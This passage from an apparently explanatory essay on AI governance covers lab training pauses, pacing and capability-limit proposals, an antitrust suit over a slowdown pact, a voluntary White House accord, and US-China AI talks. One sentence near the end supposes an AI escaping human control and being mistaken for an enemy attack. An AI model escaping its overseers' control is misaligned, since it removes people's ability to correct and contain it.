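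None of these pauses was pivotal. Eleven days is 3% of a year, and six weeks is about a quarter of the lead that Scher and colleagues thought the United States had over China. The repairs may matter more than the lost time because they could make each later month of work less risky, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI systems, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two evaluators hadn't verified the company's fixes.

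Company leaders said that pausing alone wasn't enough. Amodei had published "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with it within hours. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) describes its second part, which accompanied Anthropic's delay. There, Amodei suggested that the US government should be able to block training and releases, and that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If a company would otherwise produce a new generation every six months, a 90-day wait would reduce the number of generations in three years from six to four. This would slow the race but not end it. The power to block training could do more, but an American law wouldn't bind a Chinese company.

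Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed humans, and companies would have to prove their safeguards work before each new step. This proposal comes closer to a stabilising act because it would restrict ability itself, but it needs a reliable way to measure ability and someone to enforce the limit. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Large companies would gain from such rules, but that doesn't show the danger is imaginary.

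Companies that coordinate without the government may also be breaking the law. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under American competition law for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would require an exemption, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. A pivotal process among companies would probably need a government's permission to begin.

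The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary and applies to six companies. By December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies had agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim for independent board committees to review their compliance by the same date. Good audits could make six important AI developers more careful, but the commitments don't limit how powerful an AI the companies may build, and there is no stated penalty for leaving the accord.

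#### The United States and China

In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI, whose stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so they aren't specifically about AI far beyond human ability.

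The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. It also cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

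An incident channel could stop a government from mistaking an escaped AI for an enemy attack, and the military promise might reduce the risk of accidental war, but neither restrains AI development. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. He was rejecting the kind of treaty that MIRI's researchers propose.

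Their draft allows for a slow start, with measures that build confidence and openness before any ban, so the dialogue could become a first stage if later governments wanted to go further. But a slow start would make a ban harder to enforce. If the computation needed for dangerous AI keeps falling by a factor of three each year, enforcing a treaty that arrives four years late will mean finding projects about one-eightieth the size.
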